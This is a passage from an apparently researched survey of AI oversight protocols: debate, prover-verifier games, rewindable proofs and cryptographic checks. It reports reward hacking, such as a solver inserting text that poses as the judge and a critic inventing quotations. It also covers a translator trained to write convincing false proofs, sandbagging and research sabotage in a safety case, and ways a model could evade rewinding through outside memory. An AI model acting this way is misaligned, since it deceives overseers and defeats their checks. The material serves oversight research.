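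In the original debate game, each debater could answer the other's points, but in both of these protocols Alice makes all the arguments and Bob only doubts or samples them. AISI asks whether a protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscation.

### The lower bound for black-box judgement

Li and colleagues also proved that sampling is close to the best possible. Suppose every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers, and every leaf asks the judge a different question. A checker sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice as much as it likes and may put *m* questions to the oracle. Then there is a second oracle that reverses the tree's conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most

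*m*/ρ^*d*

A checker that is right 99% of the time under both oracles therefore needs at least 0.98ρ^*d* questions, or just over a million for ρ = 4 and *d* = 10. This bound matches the number of runs in the protocol, except for a factor that depends on how reliable the answer must be.

The proof resembles the one about the lawyer's 30 optional clauses. Wherever the checker tends to look, there is some sensitive block of leaves that it will probably miss. Changing the answers in that block reverses the conclusion, and the checker notices only if it asks about a leaf in it. For trees with independent leaves, the same scale already follows from *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013), which studies how such measures behave when functions are nested.

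The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, since the checker represents both, so people don't necessarily have to answer a million questions. In doubly-efficient debate, the lawyer answers one question about her contract, while Bob predicts her opinion on all 1,999,000 pairs. The bound becomes an obstacle when the tree is too large for Bob as well. It also applies to one fixed tree, so if Alice can find a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion, a smaller bound applies.

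Within these limits, better rules of debate cannot help as long as the protocol treats human judgement as a black box. The second oracle in the proof may change a person's answer to any question, even while leaving the answers to similar questions the same. Real people answer similar questions more consistently. If lawyers agreed that two clauses can conflict only when they share a defined term, Bob could check only the pairs that share one, and a contract with 5,000 of those pairs would need 5,000 checks instead of two million. Li and colleagues' lower bound lets Alice use any strategy, so they also suggest exploiting the limits on her computing power, but they don't have a protocol that does so.

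## Prover-verifier protocols with a single prover

Li and colleagues reduced Bob's part in a debate to a task that a program could do if everybody agreed on the rule for combining answers, in which case the judge would need only one AI model. Chen and colleagues have further reasons to avoid a second model, because debate protects the judge only if training gives both models the right incentives, the models are equally able, and one of them argues for the truth. Guan and colleagues add that a judge with an honest debater already has a powerful model on her side, but oversight matters most when she doesn't know whether she can trust any model.

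Single-prover protocols drop these assumptions but cover fewer tasks. They need a conclusion that holds even if some of the oracle's answers are wrong, an oracle with a special mathematical form, or someone who vouches for every answer the oracle gives.

### Delegated computation

Cryptographers studied such protocols long before anyone applied them to AI. They wanted a customer who pays the owner of a faster computer to do a calculation to be able to check the result. The proof of IP = PSPACE was little help, because its honest prover may need exponential time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a protocol in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. As Chen and colleagues restate the theorem, for an input of length *n* and a circuit of depth *D*, the judge's running time is about *n* + *D*, ignoring logarithmic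 factors.

Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates where each gate needs the previous gate's output. A payroll calculation for a million employees is large but shallow, because no payslip depends on another, so checking it takes little more work than reading the employees' hours. A simulation with a million time steps is deep, and the judge saves work only within each step.

The protocol turns gates into polynomials and tests them at random points of a finite field, so it cannot handle a gate that stands for a lawyer's opinion.

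### Conclusions that depend on every answer

No single-prover protocol can fill this gap completely. Barbara and colleagues proved that for any *t*, some *t*-step calculations require the judge to ask the oracle a number of questions that grows in proportion to *t*. The result holds even if the judge may exchange many messages with the prover, work longer than the calculation takes and assume that the prover runs in polynomial time. When the oracle represents human judgement, the number of questions measures the human work, which is what oversight most needs to reduce.

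As with the 30 optional clauses, the difficulty arises when changing a single verdict can reverse the conclusion. The judge would have to ask the lawyer about half of the contract's 1,999,000 pairs of clauses to have an even chance of finding a single false verdict, which would take more than eight years of work.

### Spot checks for robust computations

Chen and colleagues therefore require the calculation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed.

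Suppose the caffeine review covers 10,000 studies. An expert's verdict decides whether each study is sound, and a statistical model fitted to the sound ones gives the finding. Suppose also that the evidence is clear enough, whichever way it points, that changing 100 verdicts could not reverse the finding. The review is then 1%-robust, and one prover is enough:

1. The prover states a verdict for every study.
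2. The prover shows that the finding follows from these verdicts.
3. The judge picks 300 studies at random and asks the expert about each. She rejects the finding if any verdict differs from the prover's.

To pass the second step with a false finding, the prover has to misstate more than 100 verdicts. Each random check then has more than a 1% chance of hitting a false one, so the probability that all 300 miss is below

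0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

With 459 checks it would be below 1%. These figures do not depend on the size of the review, so 300 checks would work equally well for ten million studies. An honest Bob would have reduced the 300 questions to one.

The definition needs care when earlier answers determine later questions. If the verdict on one study decides which study the reviewer reads next, a single false verdict can change the rest of the record. Chen and colleagues count an answer as altered only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. The false verdict then counts once, however many later questions it changes, and the output must withstand all those changes.

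They argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes anyway and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn is not very meaningful. They also suggest that repetition could make other tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Plain repetition doesn't help with the contract. If 100 lawyers judge each pair, the calculation has 199.9 million answers, but a dishonest prover needs to alter only 51 of them, all about the same pair. A random check would find one of those 51 about once in 3.9 million attempts. In doubly-efficient debate, the same repetition reduced *K* from about two million to less than 4, because *K* measures the effect of small changes in everybody's opinions. Robustness has to allow for large changes concentrated in one place, as a dishonest prover would make. Chen and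 colleagues leave open when redundancy makes a task robust, and which realistic oversight tasks are already robust.

The sampling also requires an honest prover to predict the expert's verdicts. The published protocols reject after a single mismatch, so a model that predicts 99% of the verdicts correctly would pass 300 checks only 4.9% of the time. The judge could allow for honest mistakes if the finding were more robust. With ε at 5%, for instance, she could make 600 checks and accept up to 18 mismatches. A prover that got 1% of its verdicts wrong would then almost always pass, while one that got 5% wrong would pass less than 2% of the time.

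Chen and colleagues assume throughout that the judge has a full description of the calculation and lacks only the means to carry it out. Their protocols don't cover tasks that only the model knows how to do, and the paper lists these as an open problem.

### Statistical and computational soundness

For 10,000 studies, the second step needs no special proof because a program can read the prover's list of verdicts and refit the statistical model. The expert still answers 300 questions. Proof systems become useful when the list and the calculation are too large even for the judge's program. But if the program reads only a few entries, the prover could make up each one when asked for it. Chen and colleagues prevent this in two ways.

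Their statistical version is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge reads only a few entries of a list. If no similar list would give the claimed result, she rejects with high probability. She checks each entry she reads with the oracle and uses the protocol for delegated computation to confirm that the entry answers the right question.

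When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must first send a checksum for each level of questions. A checksum is a short summary calculated from the list. No two lists close to the true one have the same checksum, so the prover cannot switch between similar lists as the judge's requests come in.

The computational version is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, but it needs far fewer resources. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The prover hashes each entry, hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left, which it sends to the judge. To reveal an entry later, the prover sends the entry along with the fingerprints the judge needs to recompute the final one. There are 14 of these for a list of 10,000 entries and 34 for a list of ten billion.

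The prover then uses a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 to show that it knows a complete list that matches the final fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. The judge draws 2/ε entries at random, or 200 for ε = 1%, and checks them with the oracle. If more than 1% of the list's entries are false, the probability that all 200 checks miss them is below 13.5%. Chen and colleagues guarantee an error of at most one half for the whole protocol, and the judge can reduce this error by running the protocol several times.

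There are far more possible lists than fingerprints, so some lists must share a fingerprint. A prover that could find two such lists, known as a collision, could send their common fingerprint, wait to see which entries the judge wanted, and then answer from the more convenient list. The protocol is sound only if finding a collision would take the prover too long.

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that does not need robustness. It works for oracles whose answers fit a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, and the judge must be able to query that polynomial at any point of the field. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point and makes one oracle query to check that the second polynomial's value there is the oracle's answer to the first polynomial's value. If any answer is false, the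 check can pass at only a small fraction of points. For a circuit with a million gates, an oracle of degree 100 and a 128-bit field, that is at most 10⁸ of more than 10³⁸ points.

Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, so a judge could use this protocol to check what a model has concluded from a large archive, if somebody can compute the extra values. A lawyer can't compute them for her own opinions, as the draft in which *x* is 37 showed. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Human judgement might come closer to meeting that condition.

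### Restoring the prover to a saved state

A developer who runs a model on her own machine can save its state and restore it later. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues used this ability in a protocol they call a rewindable interactive proof.

The prover works out its full record of answers and intermediate steps but does not send it. To read an entry, the judge restores the prover to its state just after it finished the record and asks for that entry alone. She restores it again before each further question, so the prover cannot adapt a reply to its earlier ones. Its possible replies therefore amount to a fixed record, even if it never wrote one down.

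Cross-examination uses separate copies of Alice for the same purpose, but it needs Bob to name the two radio masts that clash. Guan and colleagues replace Bob with an error-correcting code, which gives records that differ in one place encodings that differ in many. A few random reads can then reveal that the replies don't come from a valid record. The judge also samples the oracle's answers, as in the caffeine review. Guan and colleagues proved that rewinding one prover gives a judge the same power as questioning several provers who cannot communicate.

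The table compares the protocols, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors in the query counts and times. Here *n* is the length of the input, ℓ the number of oracle answers in the calculation, *D* its depth and *d* the number of levels of questions.

| Protocol | Provers it resists | Oracle queries | Judge's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | unlimited | 1/ε | εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n* | about *D* |
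| Robust, later questions depend on answers | unlimited | *d*/ε | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | about *dD* |
| Robust, with hash functions | polynomial-time | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time | 1 | *n* | logarithmic |
| Robust, with rewinding | unlimited, but without outside memory | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | logarithmic |

With ten billion answers and ε = 1%, the product εℓ is 100 million, which is why the statistical protocols of Chen and colleagues require so much computation. Rewinding avoids this without cryptography. The judge's program has to read the circuit once in advance, but it can then check any number of inputs. The calculation has to be robust only on the input being checked, whereas Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input.

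### The test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues measured these requirements with a variation on the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle was a classifier that guessed the digit in an image from six nonzero pixels, with the same design as that experiment's judge. Each calculation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether more than half of its guesses were a particular digit. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

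The judge made a median of about 76 oracle queries at most sizes and 80 at the largest, where a direct calculation needs 2²⁶. The number hardly grew because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. Guan and colleagues allowed the protocol an error of about one in a trillion, which takes 77 checks at ε = 0.31. The same error would take about 2,800 checks for a task with ε = 0.01.

The savings in computing time were smaller. The judge's program was faster than direct calculation only above about seven million views, and at the largest size it took 1.9 milliseconds instead of 16. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct calculation. The comparison understates the protocol's benefit, though, because the program looked up the classifier's answers in a table. If each answer came from a person or a large model, the judge would save time on much smaller calculations.

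The test shows that the protocol can run with reasonable resources, but not that it helps with a realistic oversight task. Guan and colleagues point out that a judge could have settled these majority votes without a prover by sampling about as many views herself. They also selected the 50 images partly for their robustness. The prover was an ordinary program, and they report only runs in which it was honest, so the error of one in a trillion was derived mathematically, not measured against attempts to cheat.

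A second experiment replaced the hash functions in Flock, a fast proof system for calculations without an oracle, with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from a lower security requirement, because a rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, and the judge sees it. In the ordinary version, a cheating prover can keep trying in private until it finds a false proof that passes, so Flock's default settings assume an attacker who can make an enormous number of attempts.

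### Memory outside the saved state

Rewinding fails as a safeguard if the prover can store information anywhere that the judge does not restore. A model that can save a file, post to a website or message another running program could leave itself a note about the earlier questions. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random numbers. The oracle has to answer each question the same way regardless of what anyone asked before. If the oracle is the web, a model that can edit pages can leave notes there.

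Developers can meet these conditions by running the model in a sealed virtual machine, which is easier during training than after the model has tools and internet access. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can't restore it and would have to trust the company to do so. Each restoration also requires copying the model's state, and Guan and colleagues don't count the resources this takes.

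### What the cryptographic versions assume

Chen and colleagues' hash-based protocol assumes that the prover cannot find collisions. Their protocol for low-degree oracles assumes that the prover cannot solve the short integer solution problem (SIS). This problem gives the solver a table of random numbers and asks for small whole-number multipliers for the columns, not all zero, such that the multiplied columns add up to a multiple of a fixed number in every row. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. Researchers believe both are hard because many attempts to solve them have failed.

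That evidence is weaker when the possible attacker is a new AI model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Guan and colleagues question whether cryptographic assumptions are a prudent basis for oversight. They cite AI-discovered results against the exponential time hypothesis and an October preprint that, if those results hold, gives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Much of today's cryptography depends on that problem being hard.

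In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses their researchers had found lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They added that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards include methods based on hash functions and on lattice problems, the family that includes SIS, so this is some reassurance about both of Chen and colleagues' computational protocols.

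It isn't a guarantee, because the protocols may use these problems in different forms and sizes from the standards. Anyone relying on SIS would also need to take into account Anthropic's separate papers on lattice cryptography, which the statement mentions. Constantin reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) that the companies will not publish the new methods, so outsiders cannot check how far the methods reach.

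Computational soundness requires that the model under examination cannot break the cryptography, and models have now found weaknesses that human experts had missed. Developers who rely on computational soundness therefore have to assume that the model they are training has no better attack than the ones they know about. The statistical and rewindable protocols do not need this assumption.

The problem is less severe than it is for secret messages, because a prover has to find its collision before the judge finishes checking, while an eavesdropper can store an encrypted message and decipher it years later. Developers can also change the hash function between runs.

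### Why the witness cannot always stay private

Sometimes the judge has to check a claim without seeing the data behind it. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to convince a business partner, without revealing the structure of its new drug molecule, that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A proof is zero-knowledge if the judge learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such proofs exist for every claim in NP when a program can do all the checking.

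Chiesa and colleagues proved in October 2026 that they do not exist for every calculation that consults an oracle, even if the judge may work much longer than the calculation takes. Suppose the test results are random, so one molecule's results give no clue to another's. A company without a successful molecule could pick any structure, pretend that it had passed every test and otherwise behave as an honest company would. The partner can expose the lie only by asking the laboratory about that structure. To be safe from such lies, she must therefore also ask about the honest company's molecule, and she needs its structure to do that.

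The result also applies to debate. If both debaters know the structure, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest debater knows it, the theorem still rules out a protocol that always hides it from the opponent and the judge.

The limit no longer applies if the laboratory adds a digital signature to each result. The prover can then show that it holds valid signatures for all the tests without revealing the structure or the signatures. Chiesa and colleagues point out that because the prover cannot invent a signed answer, signatures also let a judge check any calculation quickly with one prover, whether or not the calculation is robust.

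But every question in the calculation needs a signed answer. A database, or a model on trusted hardware, can produce these easily. A lawyer would have to sign her verdict on each of the 1,999,000 pairs of clauses, which would take the 17 years of work that oversight was meant to avoid. In the other protocols, the prover can replace most of her answers with predictions, but here it can't, because each answer needs her signature.

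### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proof checking is a kind of single-prover oversight already in use. If people can state a claim in a formal language such as Lean, a model can write a proof and a small program can check every step against fixed rules. The check is sound regardless of who wrote the proof, even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read. It doesn't require a second model, a robust conclusion or an assumption about cryptography.

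People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what they meant. Suppose a model proves that a program for opening image files cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. The theorem does not cover larger files or show that the program displays the right image. Statements can also be wrong in less visible ways. A programmer might ask for a proof that a sorting function always returns a list in increasing order, but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy this. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

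*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the same problem with attacks that AI models discover. A complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. It is harder to confirm that an attack on the cipher AES saves as much work as its discoverers say. A Lean proof can help, but human experts often have to check the theorem's wording.

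Spot checks are a poor substitute for this reading. A formal statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one of them can make the whole proof irrelevant, so the judgement that the statement is right is not robust. Somebody has to read the statement and all its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. Even a correct proof may establish something slightly different from what readers expect. For example, the Lean proof for doubly-efficient debate has different constants from the paper.

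## Whether trained models play the strategies the theorems assume

The theorems about debate concern strategies, but developers can't directly choose the strategy a model plays; they can only set a reward and train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters in small steps to make the attempts with the highest rewards more likely. A proof that honest play wins, or that every equilibrium is honest, doesn't establish that these steps lead to honest play.

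Training can miss a winning strategy because the model never tries it. Suppose Bob has a sound way to expose a certain kind of error but uses it in only one debate in a million. Over 100,000 training debates, he has less than a 10% chance of using it at all, and training cannot reinforce something he hasn't done. Training can also stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player although a large one would. UK AISI accepts that its guarantees concern the equilibria of games, so developers need a reason to believe that a converged training run has reached such an equilibrium.

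### Four claims in a debate-based safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper after perhaps 12 hours, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They would have to defend four claims:

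1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Complexity theory mainly addresses the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous computation that expands every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about the end of every branch. A theorem can show that the agent's answers in equilibrium match the output of this computation, up to small errors, but not that the output is true. That depends on whether the judges rule correctly, whether small errors can overturn the result, and whether step-by-step argument can settle the question at all. Good taste in choosing research projects, for instance, may be hard to defend step by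 step.

Theory also supports part of the first claim, namely that some pair of players with realistic computing power would be in equilibrium. Developers must then show that training has converged, which they can partly see from rewards levelling off, and that the equilibrium is not merely local. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence for this last step. Polynomial-time algorithms can find equilibria in games where one player commits first, but only if a table can list every strategy, which is impossible for a language model. A model might also deliberately withhold its best play during training, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

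The third claim depends on continued training, with debates about the agent's work while it is in use. The fourth depends on the setting, where a few errors should do little harm, but a low average error rate is not enough to support it. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If the bad actions were spread at random, a run would contain ten or more about once in 25,000 runs. But an agent that took ten bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average. UK AISI regards a model that controls its failures strategically as the worst case for safety. Buhl and colleagues would therefore put each finished paper through several further debates and use it only if it passed them all.

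They do not think that anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, in which Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob assigns each part a probability. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists testing such protocols as an open problem, because earlier experiments with language models had used formats closer to the original debate. Guan and Hou took up this problem in the first experiment to train language models to play prover-estimator debate.

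Their questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters, and were then trained separately. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge and labelled sub-claims true or false by majority vote over several checks.

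Bob used these labels to lower his Brier score, the average squared gap between his probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. Alice was trained by reinforcement learning, with one update for every five of Bob's. This schedule matches the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that Alice always faces a Bob who has nearly adapted to her.

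After up to 100 iterations, neither player had clearly improved. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and his Brier score kept fluctuating, although it avoided some of the worst values that an untrained pair produced. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her outputs barely differed from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's last sub-claim had little to do with the one before it, and Bob stayed close to 50% at every level, even though he had the passage in his prompt.

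Guan and Hou relate these results to four assumptions of the theorem. Bob's probabilities did not become reliably better calibrated. Alice's sub-claims drifted away from the claims they should have supported, so her splits were not stable. Neither her rewards nor her outputs suggested that she was finding best responses. The judge's labels were noisy, and the rewards depended only weakly on correctness.

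Guan and Hou call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale, which goes further than their evidence. Alice barely changed during training, so it is hard to see how the game could have settled into a dishonest equilibrium. They also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. They describe two trained systems for comparison, one that answers directly and one that uses ordinary debate, but give no results for either. Nor did they test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. It is still discouraging that Bob did not learn to estimate sub-claims well even with a stronger model labeling them for him, because developers would not have such a model on the tasks where they most need debate.

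### Networks that learn to prove and to check

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a prover together with a verifier, without a second debater. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover tries to convince it of one particular answer, right or wrong. They found that the game has desirable equilibria if the verifier commits to its strategy first or if both choose at once. Once a verifier has committed to a sound test, a prover can do no better than supply proofs that pass it. On two small algorithmic tasks, the trained verifiers remained reliable even when the researchers froze them and optimised the prover's messages directly to convince them.

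In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics. Their prover had to both find the answer and write a checkable solution, which lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it got 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee avoid this loss by dividing the prover's work. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. A "sneaky" translator, which knows the right answer, tries to write convincing proofs of wrong ones. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, in every equilibrium the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier rejects every false proof. They tested the method on grade-school problems with Llama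 2 as the translator and a smaller Qwen2 model as the verifier. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver. A single prover of the older kind was right 22.3% of the time, though Kim and Lee suspect this was partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

The soundness in the theorem did not carry over to the trained verifier. Kim and Lee trained the verifier against the first sneaky translator, then trained a second translator, starting again from the original model, against the improved verifier. The second translator needed more steps but still learned to write convincing false proofs. The experiment used the same game as the theorem, so this result bears directly on it. It suggests that two rounds of training make lying harder but not impossible. The verifier also learned from 8,000 problems with known answers, and people do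 not have such answers for the tasks that most need oversight.

Amit and colleagues' self-proving models avoid the need to train a verifier. One of their tasks is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 91 and 65, the model answers 13 and adds the multipliers 3 and −4. The verifier confirms that 13 divides both numbers and that

3 × 91 − 4 × 65 = 13

Any number that divides both 91 and 65 also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor is larger than 13. A prover that claimed the answer was 1 would always fail, because every combination of 91 and 65 is a multiple of 13. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, soundness here holds against every prover, while the model's success in convincing the verifier is an average over inputs. Poor training can therefore produce a model that fails to prove true answers, but not one that gets false answers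 accepted. This guarantee requires somebody to write the verifier, and nobody can write one that checks whether a contract clause is fair.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies when the equilibria of games between provers and learned verifiers correspond to valid proof systems. Its experiments cover a toy problem of deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, and a task in which language models check computer code. A valid proof system has to withstand the worst possible prover, but training can only approximate that prover with the provers it produces.

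Repeated questioning can compensate for a weak verifier, as it did with the two coloured balls, but only if each round gives the verifier a new chance to detect an error. A verifier that does not know the subject may overlook the same flaw every time. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports on repeated questioning between language models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the verifier's decisions to accept or reject were close to chance.

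Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek added a further level of checking in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). One model wrote mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, a second graded them and listed their flaws, and a third checked whether those flaws were real. Without the third model, the grader could have earned full reward by giving a bad proof the right low grade for invented reasons. Training with this check raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, without making the grades less accurate. The third model also produced these quality scores, so the gain does not show that the critiques would satisfy an independent checker. The theorems about debate do not cover this arrangement, even though it resembles a debate with a claim, an objection and a reply, because the grader and its checker learn from experts' marks rather than from a zero-sum game.

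### What the judge lacks: information or reasoning

Many experiments with language-model judges give the debaters a passage that the judge cannot see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used this setup with questions from QuALITY. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge, a format known as consultancy, did not improve accuracy.

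A judge who can't see the passage lacks information and may be able to answer once somebody quotes the right sentence, whereas the theorems' polynomial-time judge has the whole question but lacks the time to work it out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in earlier studies shrank when the judge could also read the passage. They also cite a 2024 Google DeepMind study, led by Kenton, in which weak models judged debates between stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, where the judge mainly lacked reasoning ability.

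Elasky and colleagues withheld no information from their judges. A strong model wrote a program or answered a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows the gain over consultancy and the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

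| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

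Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because each pairing met both conditions or neither, we can't tell from these five which condition matters more. The first gain also depends on the prompt's wording, since a simpler prompt halved it to 7.3 points.

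Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers, an error that would reward a model in training for flawed work. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found less consistent effects. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, again with no hidden information. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Voting or discussion in panels of three to seven models did not significantly improve on these results. In panels of copies of one model, minorities that started with the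 right answer switched answers more often than minorities that started with the wrong one.

These studies test a format similar to the one in the theorems, but they did not train the debaters, so the results are not evidence about equilibria. The judge also ruled on the whole answer, whereas in the theorems the debaters narrow their dispute to a single step that the judge can check reliably. If a false argument persuades the judge in such a study, the theorems do not apply, because their premise has failed. The condition Elasky and colleagues identified is still useful to developers, who can measure it on sample tasks before relying on a critic.

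### Rewarding models for winning debates

Training is harder on a judge than testing is, because the model can learn which errors the judge tends to make. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used language models, given no worked examples, to judge answers to grade-school math problems. Reinforcement learning easily found ways to exploit these judges, and the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions. Developers therefore can't protect a judge just by filtering out strange inputs.

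Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. Alice, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition mathematics problems. Bob, the same model in another role, criticised her solutions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to evaluate the results, not for training.

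Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments posing as the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained something of this kind. With Bob, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. On problems outside the training set, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, while a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers. The gain at the peak is small, but the stability is valuable because developers without true answers would not know when to stop training.

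The experiment also provides some evidence about convergence. Kenton and colleagues had each version of Alice debate versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the run, neither player made consistent progress against the other, and they did not seem to be cycling through strategies. This supports the safety case's claim that training can reach a local equilibrium. It cannot support the claim that the equilibrium is global, because the players faced only opponents from the same run.

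Bob argued less honestly than the theory of honest debate would lead one to hope. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. He sometimes found real gaps but at other times quibbled about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They describe a concurrent experiment in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, but Alice's counterpart still became more accurate.

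The rules encouraged this conduct because Bob gained only when the judge ruled against Alice, so an honest Bob could not earn a reward when her solution was right. In the original debate game, by contrast, both players may give the same answer.

Giving Alice an extra turn helped when the judge was weaker. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, although her replies relied heavily on capital letters and accusations. The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. This is a mild test of dishonesty, since a goal acquired in training may be harder to override than a sentence in a prompt.

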